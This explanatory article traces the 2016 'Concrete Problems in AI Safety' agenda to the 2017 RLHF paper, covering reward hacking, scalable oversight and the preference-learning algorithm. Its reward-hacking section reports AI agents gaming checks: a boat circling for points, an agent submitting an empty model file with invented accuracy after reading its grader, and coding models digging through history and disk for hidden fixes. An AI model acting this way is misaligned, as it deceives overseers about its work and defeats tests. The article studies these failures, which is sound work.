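# From "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) to "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017)

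## What did the 2016 paper mean by reward hacking and scalable oversight?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and four colleagues, is about accidents in machine learning, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, published in June 2017 by a team from the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind, described how to train an AI system on people's choices between short video clips. The method later became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and chatbot developers came to use it widely. Two people worked on both papers. Both papers deal with the difficulty that nobody can write down exactly what an AI system should do, and that asking a person at every step costs too much.

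Both also concern reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error. Amodei and colleagues illustrate the problems with a fictional robot that cleans offices. The robot is the agent, the system that observes an environment (an office, through a camera) and acts in it (by mopping or picking things up). Its policy is the rule for choosing an action based on what the camera shows. A reward function scores the robot's behaviour, say with one point for each mess removed. As the robot acts, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make behaviour that earned more reward more likely. The reward is the training process's only information about what the designer wants, so a vase in the robot's way doesn't matter in training unless the reward function accounts for it.

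Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford University, Paul Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley, and John Schulman at OpenAI. Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, and complained that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been "very hypothetical and speculative". Olah described the paper's five problems as minor issues at the time that would matter for future systems.

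Amodei explained the motive more fully that August in a conversation published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks from technology (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*). He had found some machine-learning research on how systems fail, but papers on related failures didn't refer to each other, many dealt with one particular application, and much of the work was older than the recent advances in neural networks. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, writers from outside machine learning, had warned for years about AI more intelligent than humans. Amodei found their work thought-provoking, but believed that a machine-learning researcher should for now stick to systems that people were building or would probably build within a few years. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was meant for the "middle space" between these two bodies of work, so its sections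 on individual problems end with experiments that a researcher could have started on in 2016.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where in the design process things go wrong. First, the designer may write down the wrong objective, so that even a system that maximised it perfectly would do harm. Two of the paper's five problems are of this kind: avoiding negative side effects, such as the broken vase, and avoiding reward hacking. Second, the designer may know the right objective, or at least have a way of checking it, but find it impractical to check often. The paper calls this problem scalable oversight ("scalable supervision" in the abstract). Third, the objective may be correct but the learning itself may cause harm, through risky experiments during training or conditions that the training data didn't cover. These are the problems of safe exploration and robustness to distributional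 shift. Of the five, reward hacking and scalable oversight lead to the 2017 work.

### Six causes of reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when the designer's written objective has an easy solution that earns a high score but defeats the purpose. The cleaning robot can switch off its camera if it is rewarded for seeing no messes, or make new messes to clean if it is rewarded for each mess it cleans up. Training can't separate these policies from ones that do the job as intended, because it uses only the score to evaluate them.

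Amodei and colleagues list six general causes of reward hacking that would make the right objective hard for anyone to choose. The list is their answer to the objection that such cases are mistakes by individual designers, who should have chosen a better reward. The causes overlap, and the list alone proves nothing, but it makes that objection less convincing.

The first source of reward hacking that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists is partially observed goals. The robot's task concerns the actual state of the office, but the robot has only its camera images, so the designer rewards what the camera shows. Mathematically, there is always a reward function that is based only on the agent's actions and observations and is equivalent to the true objective. But that function is often prohibitively hard to use because it depends on a long history of observations, such as whether there was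 coffee on the floor before the camera went dark.

Even a quantity that the robot can observe perfectly may be the wrong one to reward. Goodhart's law, from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. A designer might notice that a robot that uses more bleach generally leaves a cleaner office. But if the designer rewards bleach consumption, the robot's best policy is to pour the bleach down the drain. A feedback loop is a special case in which the measure inflates itself. An advertising system that shows popular advertisements in larger type draws more clicks to them, and those clicks count as further popularity. An advertisement that was briefly popular then stays on top permanently, drawing clicks that have little to do with how useful it is.

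Abstract rewards are the cause of reward hacking most relevant to the 2017 project. No formula defines "tidy", so a neural network would have to learn the concept from examples. But neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial counterexamples, which are inputs that produce a confidently wrong output. The input to a learned reward function can vary in thousands of directions, and an agent can exploit the function if the reward is far too high in just one of them.

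The two remaining causes are complicated systems and environmental embedding. Complicated systems have more bugs, and an agent with more available strategies has more ways of running into them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a player executing arbitrary computer code from inside a *Super Mario* game. Environmental embedding means that something physical has to compute the reward. An agent that plays a board game could in principle tamper with the sensor that counts the score, after which the score would no longer depend on the game. The paper describes this failure, often called wireheading, as especially hard to avoid, and as especially worrying where a person supplies the reward, since the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

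### The proposed remedies

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" offers ten remedies for reward hacking and calls a full solution very difficult. Three of the remedies matter for later work because they deal with learned rewards.

Reward pretraining means training the reward function in advance with supervised learning, then freezing it. The training data could be situations labelled with rewards, or recordings of behaviour from which an algorithm infers the goal. The agent plays no part in this stage, so it can't influence what the reward function learns. This prevents feedback loops and some forms of tampering. The drawback, according to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", is that the reward function can't learn anything further once the agent starts to act, which may create other weaknesses. An agent that improves will reach situations that the training data didn't cover, where the frozen function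 can only extrapolate.

An adversarial reward function is itself an agent. It would check another agent by searching for situations that the other agent rates highly and a human rates poorly, much as two neural networks train against each other in a generative adversarial network. Amodei and colleagues say the checking agent has to be more powerful than the agent it checks, in a "somewhat subtle sense", and this condition is hard to meet.

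Counterexample resistance uses existing research on adversarial inputs. A designer can train the reward network on inputs constructed to fool it, or have the network represent its own uncertainty. These methods protect only against errors in learned components, so they don't address most of the six causes of reward hacking.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also lists a simpler remedy, careful engineering, which includes testing, formal verification and sandboxes that keep the agent away from its own reward signal. Of the remedies listed, this one has the clearest numbers from recent experiments.

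### Did reward hacking become more common?

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) said that reward hacking was "likely to become more common as agents and environments increase in complexity". It cited a few real examples, including game-playing agents that exploited glitches. In another example, an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to design a circuit to keep time instead produced a radio that picked up the signal of a nearby computer.

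A better example came within six months, in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which Amodei wrote with Jack Clark. It describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. Human players try to finish the race, preferably ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark on that basis. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. This is a nearly pure example of Goodhart's law. A high score was decent evidence of good racing among people, who wanted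 to finish, and nobody had reason to doubt it until an algorithm optimised the score alone.

By 2026 agents were mostly language models with access to files and a command line. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 of these models took shortcuts on realistic work such as searching server logs or building a statistical model. Every task could be solved without a shortcut. In one run an agent read the script that would check its work, inferred that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. The share of runs with shortcuts ranged from zero for two versions of Anthropic's Claude to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

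A comparison of standard and hard versions of the same tasks comes closest to testing the 2016 prediction. The hard versions required more work to solve honestly but had the same loopholes. The rate of reward hacking rose for all 13 models, from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for OpenAI's o3 and from zero to 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too small to be reliable by itself, but the pattern across models is reliable. Agents also hacked more on longer chains of tasks, and the rate jumped sharply at the first step whose result the agent could not check for itself.

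Thaman also compared two models with the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on examples, took shortcuts in 0.6 percent of runs. R1-Zero, which went straight from initial training to RL, took them in 13.9 percent. The large gap suggests that RL teaches models to take shortcuts, but the comparison can't isolate RL as the cause because the models' later training also differed in other ways.

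When Thaman restricted file access, protected the scoring code and verified intermediate steps, the average rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. These measures did not necessarily remove the tendency, however. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 hard repair tasks from large open-source projects, after blocking the network and deleting every trace of the real fix from the project's history. Nearly every model still searched for the fix. The models typically began with an honest attempt. When that stalled, they searched the project's history for later versions, then the raw storage underneath it, and in some cases the rest of the disk. They rarely did this on easier problems. Gui thinks the models picked up the habit in training environments that leaked the answer, which is plausible, but the study didn't train any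 models to test it.

Newer generations of models do not necessarily cheat more than older ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes two models from November 2026. On ordinary tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. A gap that large between models from the same month suggests that how a developer trains a model matters a great deal. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also advises against pooling rates from different tests or inferring a general effect of model size from them. The prediction holds up best in a narrower form, that the same model will hack its reward more often when its tasks are longer and harder.

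### Scalable oversight

OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human evaluation might have been enough to stop the *CoastRunners* boat from circling. Anybody who watched it for a minute would have known that something was wrong, but most tasks take longer than that to judge.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explains scalable oversight by contrasting two signals. The designer of the cleaning robot cares about something like how happy the user would be after spending a few hours looking at the result in detail. During training, the robot can get signals that are much quicker to check, such as whether the user seems happy on walking in or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. Suppose that training takes 10,000 cleaning sessions and a proper inspection takes three hours. Inspecting every session would then take 30,000 hours, or about fifteen years of one person's full-time work. Scalable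 oversight is the problem of getting behaviour that would pass the inspection when the designer can inspect only a few sessions.

Training on a check for visible dirt instead of a thorough inspection makes reward hacking worse. Say the robot needs two minutes to clean up a mess and ten seconds to sweep it under the rug, and earns a point whenever a mess disappears from view. Sweeping messes under the rug then earns points twelve times as fast, so training pushes the policy towards hiding dirt. A thorough inspection would give no points for hidden dirt and would penalise side effects such as a scratched wall, but the check for visible dirt detects neither. A designer can therefore know the right objective and still train on a wrong one, because the oversight budget is too small for thorough inspections throughout training.

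In the interview Conn published, Amodei gave the example of a robot that finds an object on the floor. It could ask everyone in the building whether the object is theirs. It would never throw away anybody's phone, but nobody would buy it, because answering questions every two minutes is more trouble than cleaning the room oneself. Amodei wanted a robot that asks the first couple of times, picks up on cues such as where people leave their things, and then predicts the answer. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" framed this as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward only a small fraction of the time.

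In all of these examples, the verdict that takes a person's time is correct. The owner of the phone knows whose phone it is, and the user who spends hours on the office does find the dirt. The designer just can't get enough of these verdicts. A person may also be unable to reach a sound verdict however long they spend, for instance on a long technical argument in a field they don't know, and collecting verdicts more efficiently doesn't solve that problem. The 2016 definition assumes that the designer has some way of evaluating the true objective, and the solutions the paper sketched were ways to make better use of a small number of good judgments.

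## How did a proposal for limited feedback become a joint project?

In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a version of scalable oversight that researchers could study in experiments. The agent makes many complete attempts at a task, called episodes, and is evaluated on all of them, but it sees its reward for only a small fraction of the episodes or time steps. If the cleaning robot trains for 10,000 sessions and the user has time to inspect only 100, the robot has to learn from those 100 rewards how to clean well in all 10,000.

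The simplest method is to ignore the 9,900 sessions without a reward and run an ordinary RL algorithm on the rest. Amodei and colleagues used this as their baseline and expected it to learn very slowly. A good algorithm would also use the unlabelled sessions, and ideally it would learn almost as fast as if the user had inspected every one. The unlabelled sessions still show the robot what happens when it mops a carpet, even though nobody scores the result.

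In the random version of the problem, the user inspects randomly chosen sessions, while in the active version the robot requests inspections of the sessions that would teach it the most. A robot with twenty good scores for mopping the kitchen would learn little from another, but it might learn a lot from a score for its first session in a room with papers on the floor. Amodei and colleagues found the active version more interesting. A good solution would need few requests and little total training time.

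An important part of the task is to find proxies, which are easily obtained signals that predict the reward, and to learn when they are reliable. The robot's true reward is a detailed human evaluation. After a few of these, the robot could learn that a user who answers yes to "is the room clean?" usually gives a high score. It could then ask that question after sessions that get no detailed evaluation. It could use the answers to learn that a check for visible dirt is a rougher but still useful guide, and this check takes none of the user's time. The robot might then need very few detailed evaluations.

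The check for dirt stops working if the robot sweeps messes under the rug. Amodei and colleagues argued that semi-supervised RL could discourage this. An agent judged on its true reward benefits when easily observed signals remain accurate indicators of that reward, and hiding a mess makes the user's reaction less accurate. They therefore expected such an agent to avoid hiding things and perhaps to communicate more openly. This is plausible, but only if the detailed evaluations expose the hidden dirt.

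### Four ways to use unlabelled episodes

Amodei and colleagues sketched four approaches, of which supervised reward learning is closest to the 2017 algorithm. A model uses the labelled episodes to learn to predict the reward from the state of the environment, then estimates the reward for the unlabelled ones. Estimates are less certain than observed rewards, so the method gives them less weight or tracks their uncertainty. Amodei and colleagues thought this very feasible, since many RL algorithms already had a component much like a reward predictor. They also cited an earlier study that had used direct human feedback as the reward.

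In active reward learning, the agent also chooses which rewards to ask about. For example, it might learn to recognise important events, such as an explosion in a video game, and ask what reward came with them.

The other two approaches use unlabelled episodes to learn about the environment rather than the goal. In unsupervised value iteration, the agent uses the sequences of events it observed to improve its estimates of how much reward will eventually follow from each situation. In unsupervised model learning, the agent improves its predictions of what its actions will cause and uses those predictions to plan.

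Amodei and colleagues also listed two alternatives to semi-supervised RL. In distant supervision, a person gives rough hints or facts about the system's decisions as a whole instead of evaluating individual decisions. In hierarchical RL, a top-level agent learns from rare rewards and delegates the details to sub-agents, which it rewards much more often.

### The proposed experiments and the 2017 tasks

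The 2016 paper proposed three steps of increasing difficulty. A researcher would start with a basic control task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and show the agent its reward on a random 10 percent of episodes. Amodei and colleagues thought this was quite likely to work because the reward is so simple. The second step was Atari video games, where an agent might work out the scoring by asking for its reward at a few well-chosen moments, such as when enemy ships blow up in *Space Invaders*. The third was a task with a much more complex reward, preferably in the real world, like robot locomotion or industrial control. If the agent learned from little enough data, a person could provide the rewards directly.

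The tasks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) follow this plan closely. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, including *Space Invaders*. One of the robotics tasks was a simple pendulum, which they included because its difficulty was typical of earlier research. Others involved making simulated robots move. Some new behaviours, such as a backflip, had no existing reward function.

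The 2017 team departed from the plan by simulating all the robots and by having people give feedback on the Atari games as well as on locomotion. It also left out a variant that Amodei and colleagues had suggested for studying reward hacking, an Atari game in which the agent could change the displayed score without changing the real one.

### From June 2016 to June 2017

Amodei moved from Google Brain to OpenAI in about July 2016, as he recalled in an interview with Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. In a staff update that August, OpenAI introduced him as a main co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". In a conversation published by Conn the same month, Amodei called the paper "more kind of an agenda paper" and said that he and his co-authors intended to follow it with papers on real systems. He was already working on this at OpenAI and expected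 to keep collaborating with Google. He said this almost a year before the 2017 paper appeared, which is good evidence that the follow-up was planned.

In its December 2016 post about the boat that circled for points, OpenAI listed human feedback as one of three possible remedies. People could evaluate the quality of episodes or share control with the agent. The other remedies were learning from human demonstrations and using many similar games to infer a "common sense" reward.

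Greg Brockman reported in a *Team update* that Christiano first came to OpenAI while a doctoral student at Berkeley. By January 2017, according to OpenAI's *Team update*, Christiano had moved from an internship to a full-time job and the engineer Tom Brown had joined. Christiano later recalled that he had considered demonstrating the method with only synthetic feedback. In such an experiment, a program answers each query using the environment's own reward, which shows how many answers the algorithm needs without employing people to give them. Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that results with real people would be more convincing. The 2017 paper includes both kinds of experiment.

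In March 2017 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years, after OpenAI approached it about funding for safety research. Amodei and Christiano were both technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. The grant shows a growing interest in safety research, but it was for OpenAI's general support, so it doesn't explain this project.

The other half of the team, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, worked at DeepMind, Google's sister company in London. Their *Learning through human feedback* (2017), published on 12 June, presented the work as the first results of a collaboration with OpenAI on technical AI safety. The next day, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) announced that the two laboratories planned to continue the collaboration. That July, Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI's safety team had so far consisted of himself and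 Christiano.

### How closely the two papers are related

The 2017 paper offers only weak evidence that its algorithm came from the 2016 proposal. Christiano and colleagues cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" twice, once on the danger that an agent's objective won't match human values and once on the strange behaviour that an incomplete reward predictor can cause. Neither citation is about semi-supervised RL. For the algorithm itself, they credit earlier research on learning from preferences.

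The people involved described a closer connection. Leike and colleagues recommended the 2016 paper as background reading. Amodei told Wiblin that the 2017 paper dealt with the "reward hacking, scalable supervision side of things", and that he and others had written follow-ups to carry out the 2016 agenda. These statements, the two shared authors and the similar experiments are strong evidence that the 2017 project belonged to the same research programme.

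But the idea of learning from scarce feedback was older than either paper. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote to the 2016 paper that their discussion of semi-supervised RL drew heavily on an informal essay by one of its six authors. Christiano has said he first wrote about the subject in 2015. The 2016 paper probably added a standard definition and a set of experiments.

The biggest change in 2017 was the form of the feedback. In semi-supervised RL, the agent occasionally sees a reward, which is a number. Christiano and colleagues instead showed a person two clips and asked which was better, so the agent never saw a true reward. They had found that it was much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Someone watching a simulated robot stumble may not know whether it deserves a 3 or a 4 out of 10, but can usually tell which of two attempts looks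 more like walking.

The evaluations also became much shorter than the hours-long office inspection that Amodei and colleagues had imagined. In 2017, people watched clips of one or two seconds and typically answered within five seconds. The project had no slower, more thorough evaluation to compare these answers with. It therefore included supervised and active reward learning but not the search for proxies of a detailed human evaluation, the part of the 2016 proposal that dealt most directly with work that takes a long time to judge.

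### Why they worked on it

Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people rate a system's actions by their likely consequences and to train the system to act in ways they rated highly. He expected serious difficulties, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well in training and later do great damage before anybody could react. But most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought human judgments were too costly to train on, so they had little interest in what would go wrong if such training worked. He hoped a working version would get them to study those deeper problems.

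Amodei was worried about an imbalance in AI research. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a summary of an interview from that July, he divided intelligence into making predictions, acting on them, and having complex goals. Researchers had concentrated on prediction and action because tasks such as winning at Go have goals that are easy to specify. If those two abilities got far ahead of the third, people might build very capable systems before they had much experience giving them complicated goals.

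Amodei also wanted the 2017 paper to show his colleagues at OpenAI that useful safety research was already possible. Many of them doubted it, he told Wiblin. The paper helped some of them understand what he meant by safety work, but others saw ordinary machine learning with no clear connection to more powerful systems. Amodei admitted that the second group might turn out to be right.

### Did the research do harm?

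Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. When Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the board of OpenAI's foundation, it credited him with foundational work on RLHF. Some people who worry about AI risk think this work increased it.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made this case to Christiano in early 2023, soon after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. He argued that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling AI products. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model that had attracted far less attention, and that it accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. He estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI and had brought human-level AI forward by roughly 8 to 16 weeks. He also worried that it had started a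 race between Microsoft and Google.

Christiano replied that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations. He attributed its success mainly to a convenient product and to a public that hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. He also thought other developers would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially. He was willing to accept the figure of $10 billion, which was 2 to 5 percent of Habryka's estimate of total AI investment, but he thought ChatGPT's release had sped things up by only one to four weeks. He guessed his own work at OpenAI had made a difference of days.

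These figures are all guesses, and the two estimates for ChatGPT are only weeks apart. The more important disagreement is about what would have happened without RLHF. Habryka thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023, showed how badly a product could turn out without RLHF. But this was weak evidence, because outsiders were guessing at how Microsoft had trained the chatbot. Another participant thought Microsoft had done the training poorly, and that good examples alone would have produced a better result.

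Christiano thought a better argument against the early work was that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on problems that smaller models were good enough for. He had wanted RLHF to exist early so that researchers could move on to methods for judging harder tasks, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a person. Those methods turned out to need language models about a hundred times larger than he had expected.

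## How does the 2017 algorithm learn a goal from comparisons?

An RL agent needs a reward for every step it takes. The Atari agents in the 2017 experiments trained for 50 million steps, or about 930 hours of play at the speed of the clips that people watched. One person working full-time would need more than five months to score all of it at that speed. To train such agents on human feedback, Christiano and colleagues had to reduce the amount of feedback by several orders of magnitude.

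The 2017 algorithm trains a neural network, called a reward predictor, to estimate the reward from a person's comparisons. The person makes a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons, and the agent trains on the network's estimates, which take almost no effort to produce. OpenAI reported that a simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons. These took a person less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience. Nobody had to demonstrate a backflip, which would have been hard because the robot's body is nothing like a human's.

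### Three processes that run at the same time

In one process, the agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more predicted reward. The reward predictor estimates the reward for each step from the agent's observation and action, or from the last four frames in Atari games.

In another process, the software cuts pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a person, who can choose either clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell". The instructions were to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, because two clips almost never start from the same one. If a player shoots an enemy ship while losing badly in one clip, and a player gets shot while far ahead in the other, the first clip is better.

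The remaining process trains the reward predictor on the comparisons. The agent's behaviour goes to the person, the person's comparisons go to the predictor, and the updated predictor goes back to the agent. The processes run asynchronously, so none waits for the others. For example, the agent keeps training on the current predictor while the person is still deciding.

### From choices to rewards

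A comparison shows only which clip a person prefers, but RL needs a number for every step. Christiano and colleagues connected the two with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores. Let *a* be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps in clip A, and *b* the same sum for clip B. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is:

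P(A) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

Here exp(*a*) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power *a*. If the sums are equal, the probability is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as *a* rises above *b*. The probability depends only on the difference between the sums, much as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the probability that one will beat the other.

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2.0 for clip A and 1.0 for clip B. Then exp(2.0) is 7.389 and exp(1.0) is 2.718, so the probability that a person chooses A is 7.389 / (7.389 + 2.718), or 0.731. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. The probability of choosing A is then 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708.

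The predictor trains by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which measures how poorly its probabilities fit the person's answers:

loss = −(*m* × ln P(A) + (1 − *m*) × ln P(B))

The value of *m* is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B and 0.5 for a tie. The software discards "can't tell" answers. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.708 = 0.345 if the person picks A, and −ln 0.292 = 1.231 if they pick B. Training adjusts the network to lower the total loss over many comparisons. When the person picks B, this tends to raise the predicted rewards for what happens in B and lower them for what happens in A. A tie gives the average of the two losses, 0.788, which training can reduce by bringing the two sums closer.

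The person doesn't have to point out which moment determined their choice. If they keep choosing other clips over ones in which the ball gets past the paddle, the network can reduce its training loss by assigning low rewards to the frames where that happens. It can then recognise the same event in play that nobody has judged.

The allowance for random answers limits the effect of a mistaken click. If the sums differed by 10, choosing the worse clip would give a loss of about 10 under the basic formula. With the allowance, neither choice has a probability below 0.05, so the loss can't exceed about 3. But this is still a simple model of human error. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based RL, uses the same formula but warns that ignoring a teacher's particular irrationalities and biases can lead to poor inferences about what the teacher wants. The formula also gives every moment in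 a clip equal weight, as if people didn't care whether something good happened early or late.

Comparisons leave the zero point of the reward undetermined. If the predictor added 1 to the reward for every step, the sums for two 25-step clips would rise from 2.0 and 1.0 to 27.0 and 26.0. Because the clips are equally long, the difference would still be 1.0, and the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip would still be 0.731. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero before passing them to the RL algorithm. They also scaled them to a fixed spread, since doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

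Adding a constant to the reward would matter if the agent could end an episode early. Adding 1 at every step would favor longer episodes, and subtracting 1 would encourage the agent to finish quickly. Christiano and colleagues had removed variable-length episodes for a different reason: ending an episode when the robot falls over reveals part of the goal.

### Keeping the predictor from overfitting

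A neural network can fit a few hundred comparisons closely and still give poor estimates for new behaviour, so Christiano and colleagues usually trained three predictors and averaged their outputs. They trained each one on its own random sample of the collected comparisons, with repeats allowed. They normalised each predictor's output before averaging so that the predictor with the largest numbers would not dominate.

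For each predictor, the software also sets aside 1/e of the comparisons, about 37 percent, to test the predictor on answers it hasn't trained on. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights in the network, discourages the predictor from memorising individual comparisons. The software adjusts the penalty to keep the loss on the held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A ratio of 2 would probably mean that the predictor was memorising and that a stronger penalty would help, while a ratio close to 1 might mean that the penalty was preventing it from learning details that matter. The Atari predictors also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

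### Choosing what to ask and when

The software also uses the three predictors to help select which clips the person sees. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, has each predictor estimate the person's choice, and keeps the pairs whose estimates vary most across the predictors. Christiano and colleagues compared this to a method that Christian Daniel and colleagues published in 2014, two years before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested active reward learning.

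Suppose the three predictors give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the person will prefer clip A. The average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.107. For another pair they give 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45, which have the same average but a variance of only 0.002. All three estimates for this second pair are close to a tie, so the person's answer would probably improve the predictors little. The software would ask the person about the first pair, because at least one of its estimates must be badly wrong.

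Christiano and colleagues called this way of choosing pairs a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random. Ideally, the software would estimate how much a person's answer about each pair would improve the predictor, then ask about the pair with the highest estimate. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, still described this kind of selection as an important research challenge.

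The timing of the comparisons involves a trade-off, because the agent needs a reasonable predictor from the start but will later reach situations that never came up in its early behaviour. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy that moved at random. After *T* frames of training, the software requested comparisons at a rate proportional to 2,000,000 / (*T* + 2,000,000), which fell to half its initial value after 2 million frames and to a quarter after 6 million. Atari runs began with 500 comparisons of random play and followed a slower schedule, in which the rate halved after about 5 million frames. The software also trained the Atari predictor on the initial comparisons before RL began, since an untrained predictor could have caused lasting bad behaviour in the agent. With real people the schedule was only approximate, because they worked at uneven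 rates.

For Atari games, the predictor trained repeatedly on only the latest 3,000 comparisons. By the end of a run with 5,500 comparisons, it had dropped the oldest 2,500, including all those from random play. This gave more weight to the situations the agent was reaching, but the predictor might stop reflecting what people thought of behaviour that the agent no longer showed.

### Training on a reward that keeps changing

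In ordinary RL the reward function stays the same, but here it changes whenever the predictor updates. The same jump might get a high reward at first and a low one later, after a person has seen where it leads. Christiano and colleagues therefore preferred policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly so that actions with better results become more likely. Other researchers had already used these methods successfully with changing rewards.

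"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" uses advantage actor-critic (A2C) for Atari and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the robots. Both learn from behaviour the current policy just produced, so the rewards come from a recent version of the predictor. An algorithm that reused a large store of old experience would also reuse outdated rewards, unless it recalculated them.

A2C reinforces actions that turn out better than expected. TRPO limits how much the policy can change in one update, and normally relies on this limit to keep the agent exploring. The limit may not be enough when the reward is changing, because the agent can settle on a behaviour before the predictor has learned that something else is better. Christiano and colleagues therefore adjusted TRPO's entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping actions varied. They left the other RL settings at values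 that had worked well on ordinary tasks.

### Earlier work on human ratings and preferences

Researchers had been training agents on models of human feedback since at least 2009, when Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* introduced a method called TAMER. A person watches the agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent learns to predict these signals and chooses the action with the highest predicted approval. Nine people, some of whom couldn't program, trained agents to play *Tetris*, and by the third game the agents cleared an average of about 66 lines. Some algorithms that learned without a trainer eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games and made no progress in the first hundred or more.

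A TAMER agent doesn't add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assumed that an attentive trainer would already account for an action's long-term effects. In the 2017 method, a person judges only what happens in the clip, and the RL algorithm works out which earlier actions lead to good events. Somebody comparing clips of *Pong* has to recognise a point but doesn't have to know how to set one up. The person also doesn't have to watch the agent live, so the simulation can run much faster than real time.

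In September 2017, *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues) showed that learning from ratings could be scaled up too, by extending the method to environments with high-dimensional observations.

The use of short clips also came from earlier work. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) showed an expert two short stretches of behaviour and asked which was closer to the desired behaviour. Their algorithm inferred a target policy directly, rather than learning a reward function and then running RL. One way it chose questions was to look for starting points from which two plausible policies would behave differently. On a task in which a weak car has to climb a hill, 50 well-chosen questions worked as well as more than 500 random ones, although careful selection made little difference on two of the four tasks. The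 expert in these experiments was a program. The method required a simulator that could start both clips from the same state, which Christiano and colleagues didn't need.

The overall loop in *APRIL*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), was closer to that of the 2017 method. The agent demonstrated a behaviour, an expert ranked it against the best one so far, and the agent updated its estimate of the expert's preferences before trying again. On the car task and a simulated cancer treatment, the agent needed about 15 rankings to match a method that started with an expert demonstration. A program again simulated the expert. The agent had to show complete attempts, but Akrour and colleagues suggested that future work could learn from fragments, because an expert might dislike only part of an attempt.

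*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) added a model of the user's mistakes. Simulated users made more mistakes when the algorithm underestimated their competence, because it then learned more slowly and kept showing them poor attempts that were hard to rank. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed a fixed error rate of 10 percent, which can't adapt to a particular person.

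Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a more general theory of how a machine can learn what a person wants. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, usually by assuming that they pursue their goal efficiently. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function, so the person has a reason to teach the robot.

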